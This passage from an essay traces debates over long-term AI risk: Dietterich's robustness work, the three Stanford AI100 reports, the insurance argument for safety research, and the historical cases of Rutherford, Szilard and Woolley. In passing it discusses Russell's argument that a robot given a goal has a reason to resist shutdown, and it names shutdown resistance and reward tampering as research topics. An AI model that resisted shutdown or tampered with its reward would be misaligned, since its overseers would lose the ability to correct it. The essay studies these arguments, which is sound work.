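Dietterich listed five things a high-stakes system must withstand: mistakes by its operators, misspecified goals, cyberattacks, errors in its model of the world, and features of the world that the model leaves out. He called misspecified goals "a particularly serious form of human error" and used the airport example again to illustrate them. He then set aside the first three items to focus on faulty and incomplete models.

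Dietterich's diagnosis was nevertheless close to Russell's. AI researchers usually frame problems as optimisation, which assumes that the objective is correct. Dietterich observed that the best solution often lies at the very edge of what the constraints allow, which is "precisely where the model is most likely to be incorrect". Russell had similarly warned that an optimiser pushes whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme. Dietterich contrasted optimisation with evolution, which produces organisms that survive in a world they understand poorly.

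Dietterich described eight ideas for making AI robust, four for uncertainty that a system represents and four for what its model leaves out. One of the first four is to plan for bad outcomes instead of the average. A planner can maximise the average of the worst 10 per cent of results, known as the conditional value at risk. In his illustration, this raised that average from 3.06 to 3.94 but gave up many of the best results. Researchers had proved that this method also protects against errors in the model. It gives the same plan as playing against an adversary who can make any course of events up to ten times as likely as the model predicts.

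That protection covers only events the model includes, and the remaining four ideas address what it lacks. Dietterich's group had trained a program to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 categories. Real samples also contain leaves, twigs and unfamiliar species, which the program had to put into one of those categories too. When the group let it reject pictures it classified with low confidence, it wrongly rejected more than 20 per cent of the known insects and accepted the same share of unknown objects. A separate anomaly detector did better in a test with letters of the alphabet, but to miss fewer than 5 per cent of the unfamiliar letters it had to raise false alarms on half of the familiar ones. With that many false alarms, the detection of "unknown unknowns" was far from ready in 2016 for the uses he had listed.

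His other ideas for handling incomplete models were to learn causes instead of correlations, to combine several methods so that one can succeed where another fails, and to give systems more knowledge. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*, his project for the open letter's grant programme also proposed that a system consider as many variables as possible so that it notices unknown side effects of its actions. This would help the irrigation controller that had no concept of a village, if it also treated a drained village as something to avoid.

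### What the two authors have said since

Dietterich has kept his focus on robustness. In *AI in Open Worlds*, a talk he gave as an emeritus professor to the field's main international conference, Dietterich (2024) reported that, since his address, there had been progress in detecting anomalies with deep learning and in detecting near misses, so that people can learn from failures that almost happened. The talk continues his 2016 programme and is poor evidence of what he thinks about superintelligence.

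Horvitz, who had become Microsoft's chief scientific officer, has moved further. With three leaders of the Stanford study, including Peter Stone, he published *Now, Later, and Lasting*, a list of ten priorities for AI, in the June 2024 issue of Communications of the ACM (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024). The tenth concerns catastrophic outcomes, including "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". Horvitz and his colleagues wanted researchers to simulate such outcomes, and laws to bar the use of powerful systems that did not meet standards of due diligence.

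In 2015 Horvitz told an audience that he did not believe people would lose control of AI, and he asked for safety practices only if research found a significant risk. In 2024 he asked for legislation without waiting for such a finding. The 2024 text was written jointly and gives no probabilities, so it does not show that he had come to expect a catastrophe. It restores, in stronger form, the condition on deployment that he and Dietterich had dropped between January and October 2015.

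## The Stanford AI100 report's finding of no imminent threat

On 1 September 2016, Stanford's AI100 study, a project Horvitz had founded, published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. Its panel of 17 people found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The report came closer to representing the field's view than what Dietterich and Horvitz had written as individuals. Russell agreed with the finding but objected to the claims around it, above all a sentence suggesting that superhuman robots were probably impossible.

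### From Horvitz's memo to a permanent study

In *Reflections and Framing*, the web edition of the memo that set out the project, Horvitz (2014) traced AI100 to the AAAI panel on long-term AI futures that he had commissioned in 2008. The panel was a one-year study, and Horvitz wanted one that would never end. He and his wife, Mary, gave Stanford the endowment, which is meant to keep AI100 going "for as long as Stanford exists", as he put it in slides from December 2016.

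In the same slides he summed up the AAAI panel's view of the long term as "Differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence", whereas in 2009 he and Selman had reported "overall skepticism". Both descriptions can be true, since a mostly sceptical group can include people who disagree, but by 2016 he was drawing attention to the disagreement.

Stanford launched the AI100 study in December 2014. The study's 2015 slides quote the university's president, John Hennessy, who felt "obliged and qualified to host a conversation" about how AI would affect the next two generations. A standing committee oversees the study and appoints its panels. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, was the committee's first chair, and Horvitz was one of its seven members. His timeline for the committees and panels runs to 2115.

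The memo named 18 subjects for the study, including "loss of control of AI systems," which it listed separately from safety. Horvitz asked whether the feared outcomes were possible, how they might come about, and what research would help people understand or prevent them, but the standing committee gave its first panel a different task.

### A North American city in 2030

Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, explained how the report's subject was chosen. The committee had expected to spend several years choosing a subject and recruiting a panel, but within a few months AI was attracting so much public interest that it decided to hurry. It considered a general survey of the field, or a close study of one technology or industry, and settled on everyday life in a typical North American city up to 2030. It chose a city because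 many kinds of AI would be used there together, and limited the study to North America because the panel had no time to study how cities differ around the world.

The committee asked the panel to identify likely advances over 15 years and their effects on daily life, specify the engineering, policy and legal work those advances would require, and consider how to steer the results to benefit society. The panel narrowed this to eight domains: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment, and entertainment. Because the panel focused on cities, it left out military uses, although Russell and Dietterich were both campaigning against autonomous weapons at the time.

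| Workplace in 2016 | Panel members |
|---|---|
| Universities in the United States | Peter Stone (chair) and William Press (Texas at Austin), Erik Brynjolfsson and Julie Shah (MIT), Ryan Calo (Washington), Greg Hager (Johns Hopkins), Julia Hirschberg (Columbia), David Parkes (Harvard), AnnaLee Saxenian (Berkeley), Milind Tambe (Southern California) |
| Universities elsewhere | Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan (IIT Bombay), Sarit Kraus (Bar-Ilan), Kevin Leyton-Brown (British Columbia) |
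| Companies and independent institutes | Rodney Brooks (Rethink Robotics), Oren Etzioni (Allen Institute for AI), Ece Kamar (Microsoft), Astro Teller (Google X) |

Most of the panel's members were AI researchers, though Brynjolfsson is an economist and Calo a law professor. Some had advised on the open letter's research agenda, but none was known mainly for work on long-term risk, and Brooks and Etzioni were among the best-known sceptics of it. Grosz and Stone admitted that the rushed schedule had left the panel less varied by geography and field than they wanted.

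The members chose their topics in online meetings, then drafted much of the text in a single day at AAAI's conference in February 2016. They chose the main messages at another conference in July. GeekWire, a technology news site, put the report's length at 28,000 words. The report has an executive summary, a five-page overview and a long core on the eight domains. The panel's best-known remarks on danger to humanity are in the summary and the overview, the parts that most people read. The core presents the panel's evidence and covers subjects such as buses and clinics.

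### No imminent threat

In the executive summary, the panel contrasted its view with "the more fantastic predictions for AI in the popular press" and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind." The word "found" suggests that the panel had investigated the question, which the committee had not asked it to do. But the panel had examined the state of the technology, and what it learned bears on whether a threat was imminent.

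AI100's *Overview* supports this finding. None of the approaches the panel considered suggested that a "general purpose" AI yet existed. AI systems were specialised, and each application required "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction." A program that reads X-rays cannot start trading shares or resist its operators. It was sound to argue in 2016 that if every new ability takes a team several years to build, nobody is likely to build a dangerous general-purpose system by accident soon.

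The report's argument that there is no imminent threat becomes weaker towards the end of the panel's 15-year period, because it assumes that people will go on building AI one application at a time. The panel expected self-driving vehicles to become common soon and "traffic jams and parking challenges" to become obsolete. In the overview, it imagined flying vehicles and personal robots in the typical city of 2030. But it did not imagine a single program that would tutor children, translate contracts and write software, although companies were selling such programs well before 2026.

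Ten years without a catastrophe fit the panel's finding and Russell's view equally well, since Russell did not expect a catastrophe by 2026 either, so they are not evidence for one view over the other.

### No machines with goals of their own

"No machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent have been developed," the panel wrote in the next sentence of the summary, and it thought them unlikely "in the near future". The statement about existing machines was correct. DeepMind's Atari player, for instance, did not plan beyond the end of the game. The forecast is harder to check because the panel gave no date and did not define "self-sustaining".

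The panel's evidence supports this claim less well. The members had shown that existing systems were narrow, but a narrow system can still pursue a goal for years, as a reservoir controller might. Systems with very broad abilities can also have no goal beyond answering the next question. The range of a system's abilities is therefore weak evidence of how long it will pursue a goal.

The claim also does not refute Russell's argument. His coffee-fetching robot has one goal, which a person gave it an hour ago and which is not self-sustaining, yet it still has a reason to resist shutdown. A reader who took the panel to mean that only machines with purposes of their own could be dangerous would have been reassured about a different danger from the one Russell described.

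### No superhuman robots

The panel went further in the overview, calling the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels "fictional." It added that no "race of superhuman robots" was "on the horizon or probably even possible," which is both a forecast and a claim about what anyone could ever build.

The panel did give some support for the forecast, at least for robots with bodies. Reliable mechanical parts are expensive, and the members expected cost and technical limits to confine commercial robots to narrow uses "for the foreseeable future". Robot vacuum cleaners had been on sale for years, but no much more capable robots had become common in homes. However, the dangerous machine in Russell's writing acts through screens and computer networks and doesn't need a body, so the cost of mechanical parts wouldn't limit it.

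The panel gave no argument in the overview for the claim that such machines are probably impossible. To support it, the panel would have needed some reason to think that no machine can do much better than a human brain. The closest argument in the literature of the time is the complexity argument that Dietterich and Horvitz had used a year earlier, but it concerns runaway self-improvement and does not show that machines must stay close to human ability.

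The panel also expected one kind of superhuman robot quite soon. In the same overview, it discussed what would happen "as cars become better drivers than people" and counted self-driving cars among physically embodied AI systems. Its sentence about superhuman robots must therefore refer either to machines that beat people at nearly everything or to the conquering robot armies in films. If the panel meant the armies, it was right about the timing, but it was answering film-makers and not any of the researchers who had raised concerns. The words "superhuman" and "possible" suggest the first reading, and Russell and Tegmark both took it that way.

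On the broader reading, this is the only one of the panel's claims that the other documents of 2015 and 2016 contradict. None of them described a catastrophe as imminent or said that machines with lasting goals of their own already existed. But Russell assumed throughout his argument that machines could come to make better decisions than people. Walsh was sceptical about an intelligence explosion but still expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. Dietterich and Horvitz doubted that machines would improve themselves without limit, but they did not call superhuman ability impossible, and they wanted colleagues to keep studying how people might lose control.

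The conflict with the open letter's research agenda is less direct. The agenda claims only a "nonnegligible" chance that researchers would build systems better than people at most cognitive tasks. Someone could think there is a 40 per cent chance that such systems are possible at all and, if they are, a one in four chance that researchers will build them in the foreseeable future. That person would agree with the panel that such systems are "probably" impossible, yet would still put the overall chance of their being built in that time at 10 per cent, which is not negligible. A panel member could therefore have signed the letter without contradicting the panel's view, though few readers would have guessed this from the overview.

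Looking beyond 2030, the panel suggested that AI might become "a radically different mechanism for wealth creation", with everyone entitled to a share of the proceeds, and that it was not too soon to debate how to divide them. AI that could support everyone would have to be far more capable than anything the panel described in its eight domains. The panel was willing to discuss sharing the wealth from such AI, but the overview has no comparable discussion of how people would keep it under control.

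### Fear as a hazard

The members had a practical reason for wanting to calm people down. In the executive summary, they warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting missteps would slow AI's development or drive it underground, and hinder work on making it safe and reliable. In the body of the report, they wrote that misunderstandings about AI "could fuel opposition to technologies with the potential to benefit everyone", and that "Poorly informed regulation that stifles innovation would be a tragic mistake."

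Horvitz had expressed a similar worry in his memo. The panel added the claim that fear would harm safety research itself, which is plausible if frightened governments push research into secret laboratories. The previous 18 months suggested the opposite, however, since Musk, whose warnings in 2014 were among the most alarming, had paid for most of the first large programme of grants on the subject. Alarm can both help and harm safety research, and the panel could not have known which effect would be larger.

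The panel supported some oversight. According to Horvitz, it thought attempts to regulate AI in general were misguided because "AI isn't one thing", and the risks in a hospital have little in common with those on a road. It wanted governments to hire people who understood the technology and to write rules for specific industries where necessary. It also wanted independent academics, officials and journalists to be able to take AI systems apart and check them for fairness, security and privacy, which many companies would not have welcomed.

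The committee thought public fear of AI was dangerous, which gave it a motive to be reassuring and weakens any reassurance it offered without evidence. This concern applies less to its finding that AI posed no imminent threat, because the committee supported that finding with a survey of existing technology and its critics accepted it.

### Russell's and Tegmark's objections

The week the report appeared, MIT Technology Review asked several researchers what they thought of it, in an article gotcha! reprinted as *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*. Russell, whose Center for Human-Compatible AI had been announced that week, accepted by email that AI was not an imminent threat. But he rejected the conclusion "that there is no long-term risk", which he thought the panel had implied by dismissing the people who had raised long-term concerns.

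Russell was objecting to an implication, since the panel had not written that there was no long-term risk. His reading was still fair, because people who are told that a danger is not imminent, is something from the movies and probably cannot exist are likely to conclude that there is nothing to study. The panel could have avoided this by adding a sentence saying that it had not examined what might happen after 2030.

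Tegmark praised the panel's discussion of AI's opportunities but thought it might have been too hasty in dismissing the risks of unforeseen technological shifts. He called its claim about superhuman robots "controversial" and noted that some AI researchers considered it "too pessimistic". "Pessimistic" is apt because the panel's reassurance depended on low expectations of what its own field could achieve, while Tegmark, whom many people would have called a doomsayer, expected AI research to succeed.

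Others were pleased with the report. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who studies the ethics of autonomous weapons, called it "a refreshing change" from the "experts of doom". Etzioni, who published his own poll of researchers later that month, told the magazine that the "extreme positive hype" was wrong and that "the fearmongering is not based on any data". It is reasonable to ask for data, but the panel also had none on the limits of machine intelligence.

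Reporters were more careful about the time limit than the panel. GeekWire told its readers to put away their "Terminator" nightmares "at least for the next 15 years", and MIT Technology Review called the odds slim "within the next decade or so". Both statements were closer to the panel's evidence than its own sentence about robots.

Russell criticized the report more fully in *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that, as far as he knew, this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly said that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible, and that they had done so during a period of rapid progress. He compared them to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had known all along there would never be a cure. He complained that they had offered no argument, and asked what evidence could show that no physical arrangement of atoms will ever outperform a human brain.

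Russell suspected that researchers had two motives for saying superhuman AI is impossible. One was to avoid the awkward question of how people would keep power over machines smarter than themselves. The other was tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against anything that looks like an attack. Russell found it odd to treat "AI will succeed" as an attack on AI, and odder still to defend the field by predicting its failure.

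His complaint about the missing argument is justified, but he otherwise overstated his case. The panel wrote "probably" and was referring to superhuman robots, not to machines that only match people. The sentence also comes from an introductory passage about Hollywood, where the 17 authors may not have weighed every word. Outsiders cannot check the panel's motives, though its open worry about public opposition makes the charge of defensiveness more believable.

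### Grosz and Stone's defence

Grosz and Stone published an article in Communications of the ACM in December 2018, before Russell's book, answering questions that readers had asked them since the report came out. They defended the report mostly by explaining its scope. The panel had studied specialised AI because people were already using it, and had left aside "generalized intelligence", which was often in the news but much further off. The panel wanted to give the public an accurate picture rather than one drawn from science fiction.

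This is a good answer to the complaint that the panel wrote too little about superintelligence. A committee with a few months to consider buses and hospitals in 2030 has no duty to assess what machines might do by 2070. But by the same reasoning, if the subject was outside the panel's remit, the panel should not have said that superhuman robots were probably impossible.

Grosz and Stone also explained that the authors "deliberately did not give much weight" to positions they considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, because they wanted a balanced assessment by "the people at the heart of technological developments". What counts as balanced depends on which views are judged excessive, and the authors did not describe how they had decided this. The panel had no specialist in long-term risk, so it was badly placed to separate the careful arguments about it from the silly ones. Extreme views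 can also be right. In 2016 it would have been extreme to predict that within ten years a computer would hold a long, sensible conversation on almost any subject.

Grosz and Stone closed by arguing that people misjudge machines by expecting their abilities to go together as a person's do. People rightly assume that someone who can drive a car can also fold laundry, but for a machine the two jobs need "very different algorithms and capabilities". Success in one area is therefore little evidence of how close the next one is. This warning was useful and described the products of 2018 correctly. They went on to write that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction".

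Horvitz and the two defenders seem to have been more comfortable with some of the panel's claims than with others. In his December 2016 slides, under the heading "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'", Horvitz quoted the finding of no imminent threat and the sentence about long-term goals, but not the one about superhuman robots. Two years later, Grosz and Stone listed ten of the report's most important messages and included none of these three statements.

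By their account, the New York Times, the BBC and others covered the report, teachers used it in AI courses, and Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak at the launch of a national AI strategy. They also credited it with helping to shape a series of workshops and reports from the White House's science office. One White House report, published in October 2016, concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. The officials consulted many other people, so it's impossible to tell how much the Stanford panel influenced that conclusion.

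### The second report and the annotations of 2021

For its second report, in 2021, AI100 left the text of the first report unchanged and added notes that readers of its website can turn on and off. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* therefore still contains the sentence about superhuman robots word for word. This suits a study meant to run for a century, because later panels can see what earlier ones got wrong.

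Michael Littman, the Brown University computer scientist who had argued against "runaway intelligence" in 2015, chaired the second panel. Like the first, it had 17 members, but they now included a philosopher, a political scientist and more people from law and the social sciences, as Grosz and Stone had promised. Julie Shah returned from the first panel, and Walsh joined. The panel answered standing questions that every later panel is meant to answer again, including one about the most pressing dangers of AI.

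The second panel's title, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, was gloomier than the first's. According to GeekWire, the panel's main message was that a turning point had come and people had to pay attention to everyday uses of AI and to the ways others were abusing it. Progressive Charlestown's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021) named algorithmic discrimination and deliberate deception among those abuses. The panel gave most of its chapter on danger to near-term harms like these.

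The second AI100 report, however, did return to the subject that the first panel had left out. The second panel wrote that the consequences of losing meaningful control over AI systems become more worrying as the systems grow more capable and society comes to depend on them. It cited research on making AI less dependent on explicit objectives, which people can easily get wrong. This is Russell's programme, and by including it the panel briefly acknowledged that his concern belonged in an AI100 report. The panel gave no probability or date for a loss of control.

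Stone, who chaired the first panel, moved in the same direction. In 2024, he, Horvitz and their co-authors listed irrevocable losses of human control among the risks the field should prioritize.

### "Once seen as pure science fiction"

The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, led a panel of 12 (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The members included Walsh again and Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the standard textbook. Three authors worked in Germany (Winter, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*), so this panel was also less North American than the first.

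The panel summed up its work in 12 takeaways, which Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists in full. The tenth begins: "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". On several subjects the project had reversed its position in ten years, or come close to it:

| Subject | First panel, 2016 | Third panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | None exists; each application needs its own years of research | Millions of people use general-purpose tools |
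| Military AI | Outside the scope | "a transformative force in active conflicts" |
| The public | Misunderstandings could fuel opposition to useful technology | People have had little say in how others develop and deploy AI |
| Economic benefit | AI will lower the cost of many goods and make everyone better off | AI is "not yet paying its way" |
| Confidence in forecasts | Projections for 15 years ahead | "This report will be out of date by the time you read it" |

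The change on general-purpose AI matters most for the long-term debate. The first panel's finding of no imminent threat depended on the absence of general-purpose systems, and Grosz and Stone still called them science fiction in 2018. Wooldridge said in a statement, quoted by Constantin, that since 2021 these tools had gone from "a point of speculation to an everyday reality". Although this does not show that AI had become an imminent threat to humankind, nobody can now rule out such a threat on the ground that every system is good at only one thing.

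As the row about the public shows, the 2016 panel feared that badly informed people would interfere with AI, while another panel in the same series complained in 2026 that AI was reshaping billions of people's lives without consulting them.

The tenth takeaway does not specify the risks. Cyberattacks, military AI and faked recordings each have a separate takeaway, so the panel presumably meant something else, and the obvious candidate is machines escaping human control. But in the same sentence the panel also calls for more attention to existing ethical concerns, and "emerging" is much weaker than "imminent", so it would be wrong to read the third report as adopting Russell's views.

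The panel thought that scaling, or building AI with ever more data and computing power, was running into shortages of both. It also thought developers were turning to systems that spend longer reasoning about each question. But it admitted that few people had predicted where AI would be by 2026, and it expected the following five years "to surprise us just as much" if the pace continued. Stanford HAI, which now runs the project, wrote in a notice about the report in *Inside the AI Index* (2026) that AI had "outrun both expectations and governance".

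Some of those expectations were AI100's own. A panel that takes this lesson seriously would find it hard to write that something is probably impossible without giving a reason, and the third panel's final takeaway lacks the confidence of the 2016 overview. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* advertised a public talk on the findings for 18 November, eight days after the report came out. According to a warning in the report, it was already out of date by then.

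## Whether a distant or uncertain danger justifies research now

In the open letter's research agenda, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark tried to justify AI safety research without relying on knowing when the danger would arrive, by comparing the research to home insurance. Most of their critics thought superintelligence was too far away, too poorly understood or too distracting to work on yet, though few said it was impossible.

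### The insurance argument

Russell and colleagues argued that a modest investment in research does not require a high probability that AI will surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The probability need only be non-negligible, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. Spelled out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. There is a non-negligible probability that AI research will succeed and that its success will lead to a catastrophe.
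2. The catastrophe would be very large.
3. Research done early would avert some of the harm.
4. The research costs little.

Research is justified if p × s × H > C, where p is the probability of the catastrophe, s is the share of the harm that the research averts, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the research.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability is 1 per cent, the harm is $100 trillion and the research averts a thousandth of it. The research is then worth 0.01 × 0.001 × $100 trillion, or $1 billion. If it costs $10 million, the size of Musk's gift, it pays for itself 100 times over, and it would still break even at a probability of 1 in 10,000. A critic can reverse the result by changing any one of three inputs:

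| What the critic believes | Probability | Share averted | Value of the research | Cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing different | 1% | 0.1% | $1 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| The catastrophe is far less likely | 0.001% | 0.1% | $1 million | $10 million | No |
| Nobody knows how to work on it | 1% | 0.0001% | $1 million | $10 million | No |
| Alarm delays useful AI | 1% | 0.1% | $1 billion | $5 billion | No |

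Rodney Brooks, the robot maker who later sat on the first AI100 panel, disputed the probability of the danger. Andrew Ng, a member of the AAAI panel of 2008–09 and by then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, disputed the probability and the share of the harm that research would avert. Lanier disputed the cost. Dietterich and Horvitz leaned towards calling the probability "very small" but still wanted the research, so they must have thought the harm was large or the work inexpensive.

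In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar thought it was rational to assume that people would solve the problem of an unfriendly superintelligence, which leaves less for extra research to do. He also counted any delay to AI's benefits as a loss. But problems usually get solved because people work on them, so Agar's optimism is a weak reason not to fund that work.

The comparison with home insurance makes the argument look stronger than it is. Insurers have long records of how often houses burn, and a policy reliably pays out when one does. Nobody had records of AI catastrophes, and the research might produce nothing useful. Russell and colleagues also discussed the probability that AI research would succeed, but p in the formula is the probability of a catastrophe. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, and one success in 20 would end in catastrophe, p is 1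 per cent. The "one in 20" needs a separate argument, such as Russell's about machines with the wrong objective.

In another respect the comparison understates the case for research. Homeowners pay premiums that exceed the average payout because they could not bear the loss of a house. Someone equally cautious about human extinction would fund research that failed the formula's test. But a large enough H makes almost any p sufficient, and the same calculation would then justify spending on every imaginable catastrophe. Russell and colleagues guarded against this by requiring a non-negligible probability, but they did not specify a threshold.

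### Rutherford and the chain reaction

Russell and colleagues wrote that few researchers would confidently call the probability of success negligible, "given the track record of such predictions". They gave two examples of eminent scientists who dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived. One was Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, who on 11 September 1933 called hopes of getting power from atoms "moonshine". In his 2016 Scientific American essay, Russell wrote that Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

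Fuller accounts make Rutherford look less foolish. In the Times report, reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, and he said that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy" from them. The nucleus repels protons because both carry a positive charge. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, even fast protons hit a nucleus directly only about once in a million tries. If each hit had released 30 times the energy of one proton, firing a million protons would have returned only the energy of 30. Einstein and Niels Bohr shared Rutherford's doubts. In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported his remark as a judgment on the experimental results so far.

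Szilard's idea was to use neutrons, which have no charge and so can enter a nucleus easily. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could release four, and so on. After 80 rounds there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. But Szilard knew of no element that behaved this way. The historian Alex Wellerstein wrote on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that most of Szilard's 1934 patent describes a device that relied on carbon, beryllium and hypothetical particles made of two neutrons, and that would not have worked. Wellerstein thought it would have been "completely reasonable" to dismiss the patent at the time.

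Physicists discovered the missing ingredient, nuclear fission, in late 1938. The first self-sustaining reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech (Wattenberg 1993, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*). The "less than 24 hours" in the research agenda is therefore the time from the speech to an idea, not to a working technology.

Rutherford's speech and Szilard's idea were also connected. Szilard recalled in *England 1933* that he was pondering Rutherford's statement when he thought of the chain reaction. He placed this in the autumn of 1933 without naming a day, and historians dispute the exact date.

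Backreaction also reports that the historian John Jenkin argues Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and played down the prospect to postpone a terrible weapon. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's remark is poor evidence of how well experts forecast, because he was reassuring the public about something that worried him in private.

### Woolley, and the problem of selection

The agenda's second example was Richard Woolley, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in January 1956 as he arrived in London to become Britain's Astronomer Royal. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite 21 months later, and people walked on the Moon in 1969.

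Woolley's reason was largely financial. Time's *Science* column quoted him as doubting that anybody would "ever put up enough money to do such a thing". In a 2004 letter to Times Higher Education, Mike Dworetsky of University College London gave a longer version of Woolley's remarks, in which Woolley called the writing about space travel bilge and said a trip to the Moon would cost as much as a major war. Dworetsky argued that Woolley knew of the plans for small satellites and that his only mistake was not foreseeing that a great power would spend so much on prestige.

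This is a little generous to Woolley, who had also dismissed space rockets as impracticable in a book review 20 years earlier. But his mistake about money is more instructive for AI, because a forecast that considers only technical difficulty can fail if governments or investors spend far more than expected.

These two cases show that eminent scientists sometimes wrongly dismiss a technology, but not how often, because people remember the spectacular mistakes. If experts had dismissed 1,000 proposals and 20 had worked anyway, writers would go on quoting the 20 and forget the 980 that failed. Still, an error rate of 2 per cent would be enough for the insurance argument, which requires only a non-negligible probability.

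AI researchers have also made many mistakes in the opposite direction. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) called the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, "wildly inaccurate", although it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. They also found that experts' dates for human-level AI were no better than other people's and showed no sign of converging.

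This supports the agenda's premise better than the story about Rutherford does. If experts cannot predict when human-level AI will arrive, they cannot confidently rule it out for the next few decades, and no one can be confident that it will arrive in that time.

Estimates given in words rather than numbers made the disagreement harder to judge. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi considered a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote. Dietterich and Horvitz's "very small" could mean one in 100 or one in a million, and in the invented example above, research is worth its cost only at the first figure.

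### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng made the best-known objection in early 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He granted that people might one day die of pollution there, but thought it "just not productive to work on that right now". He said a dangerous AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016.

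If Ng was right about the timing, he had a strong case. Suppose a funder discounts future benefits by 5 per cent a year. Research that would bring a $1 billion benefit in 50 years is worth about $87 million today, which justifies spending $10 million. If the benefit comes in 300 years, the research is worth about $440 today. Many philosophers object to discounting future deaths, but even a funder who never discounts could reasonably leave the work to later generations, who will know more and have better tools.

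Russell did not think a distant danger justified waiting. He wrote in Scientific American that there were "probably decades" in which to plan for superintelligent machines, and that solving the safety problem seemed "feasible but not easy". In a later reply to Ng, IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he argued that the right time to start depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when the danger arrives, so a hard problem due in decades may need attention immediately. His example was an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, which nobody would wait until 2068 to deal with.

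Overpopulation is also an unusually slow danger. A Martian colony of 1,000 people growing by 3 per cent a year would take about 540 years to reach eight billion, and its government could track the population throughout. People might get much less warning of a machine that surpassed them.

The asteroid comparison also has a weakness. Astronomers who know an asteroid's orbit and size can work out what to build and by when, but Ng complained that nobody knew the equivalent facts about AI. Russell's reply therefore answers the objection that it is too early to start research, but not the objection that researchers would not know where to begin.

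Brooks was even more confident than Ng. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". The article also cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI as evidence that "no one knows, they just guess". This undermines his forecast, because if nobody knows the date, he had no basis for ruling out the next few centuries.

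### Studying a machine of unknown design

Ng's second argument applies whenever human-level AI might arrive. He thought it would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas" from those of 2015, and safety research on one design may be useless for another. Brooks made this argument more fully. He wrote that a program that recognised pictures of cats did not know what a cat was, and that his former company's robot vacuum cleaner did not know that people existed. A machine that could outwit people would need to understand both the world and human motives. For comparison, he noted that engineers had only recently got a winged aircraft to land on a branch, more than a century after the first ones flew.

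AI safety work has few encouraging historical precedents. *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, lists features that people had suggested AI safety work shared with few successful efforts against other risks: the danger is new, the prediction is complicated, few respected scientists are worried, the remedy is useful for little else, there is hardly any feedback, and the work starts at least 15 years ahead. AI Impacts looked for past efforts that fitted this description reasonably well, and its page has only four examples. Three are by Szilard, and the fourth is a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic war.

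Russell and colleagues' list of research topics offered an answer to this objection. Many of these topics, such as resistance to shutdown and reward tampering, do not depend on whether a machine runs on logic or on neural networks. Ng himself had helped start one of these lines of research with *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which he and Russell published in 2000. The agenda cites that paper in proposing a way to teach machines what people want.

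Szilard's patent is a better precedent for early research than his supposed race with Rutherford. He worked out parts of a reactor without knowing what would fuel it. According to Wellerstein, this gave him a useful framework when other physicists discovered fission, and he "didn't have to play catch-up".

But foresight did not give Szilard much control over events. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's study of his efforts. Szilard may have wanted his patent to keep the idea secret or to alert the armed forces, but it did neither. He later persuaded physicists to withhold sensitive results, but this ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published his, which led several powers to start weapons programmes. Szilard probably slowed the German project, though it was far behind for other reasons. He and Einstein also warned President Roosevelt, which led to a committee, but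 the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

MIRI had an interest in showing that early action works, so the mixed result it published is credible. Grace's findings weaken the third premise of the insurance argument. Szilard saw a danger 11 years early and was right about its main features, but he had trouble changing the outcome.

Research done before anyone knows how the machines will work can also assume the wrong design. Armstrong and colleagues judged Omohundro's account of AI drives much better as a warning about what general AI might do than as a claim about what it must do. The research agenda's work on machines that prove theorems about their successors has had little relevance to the neural networks that developers later built.

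### Distraction from present harm

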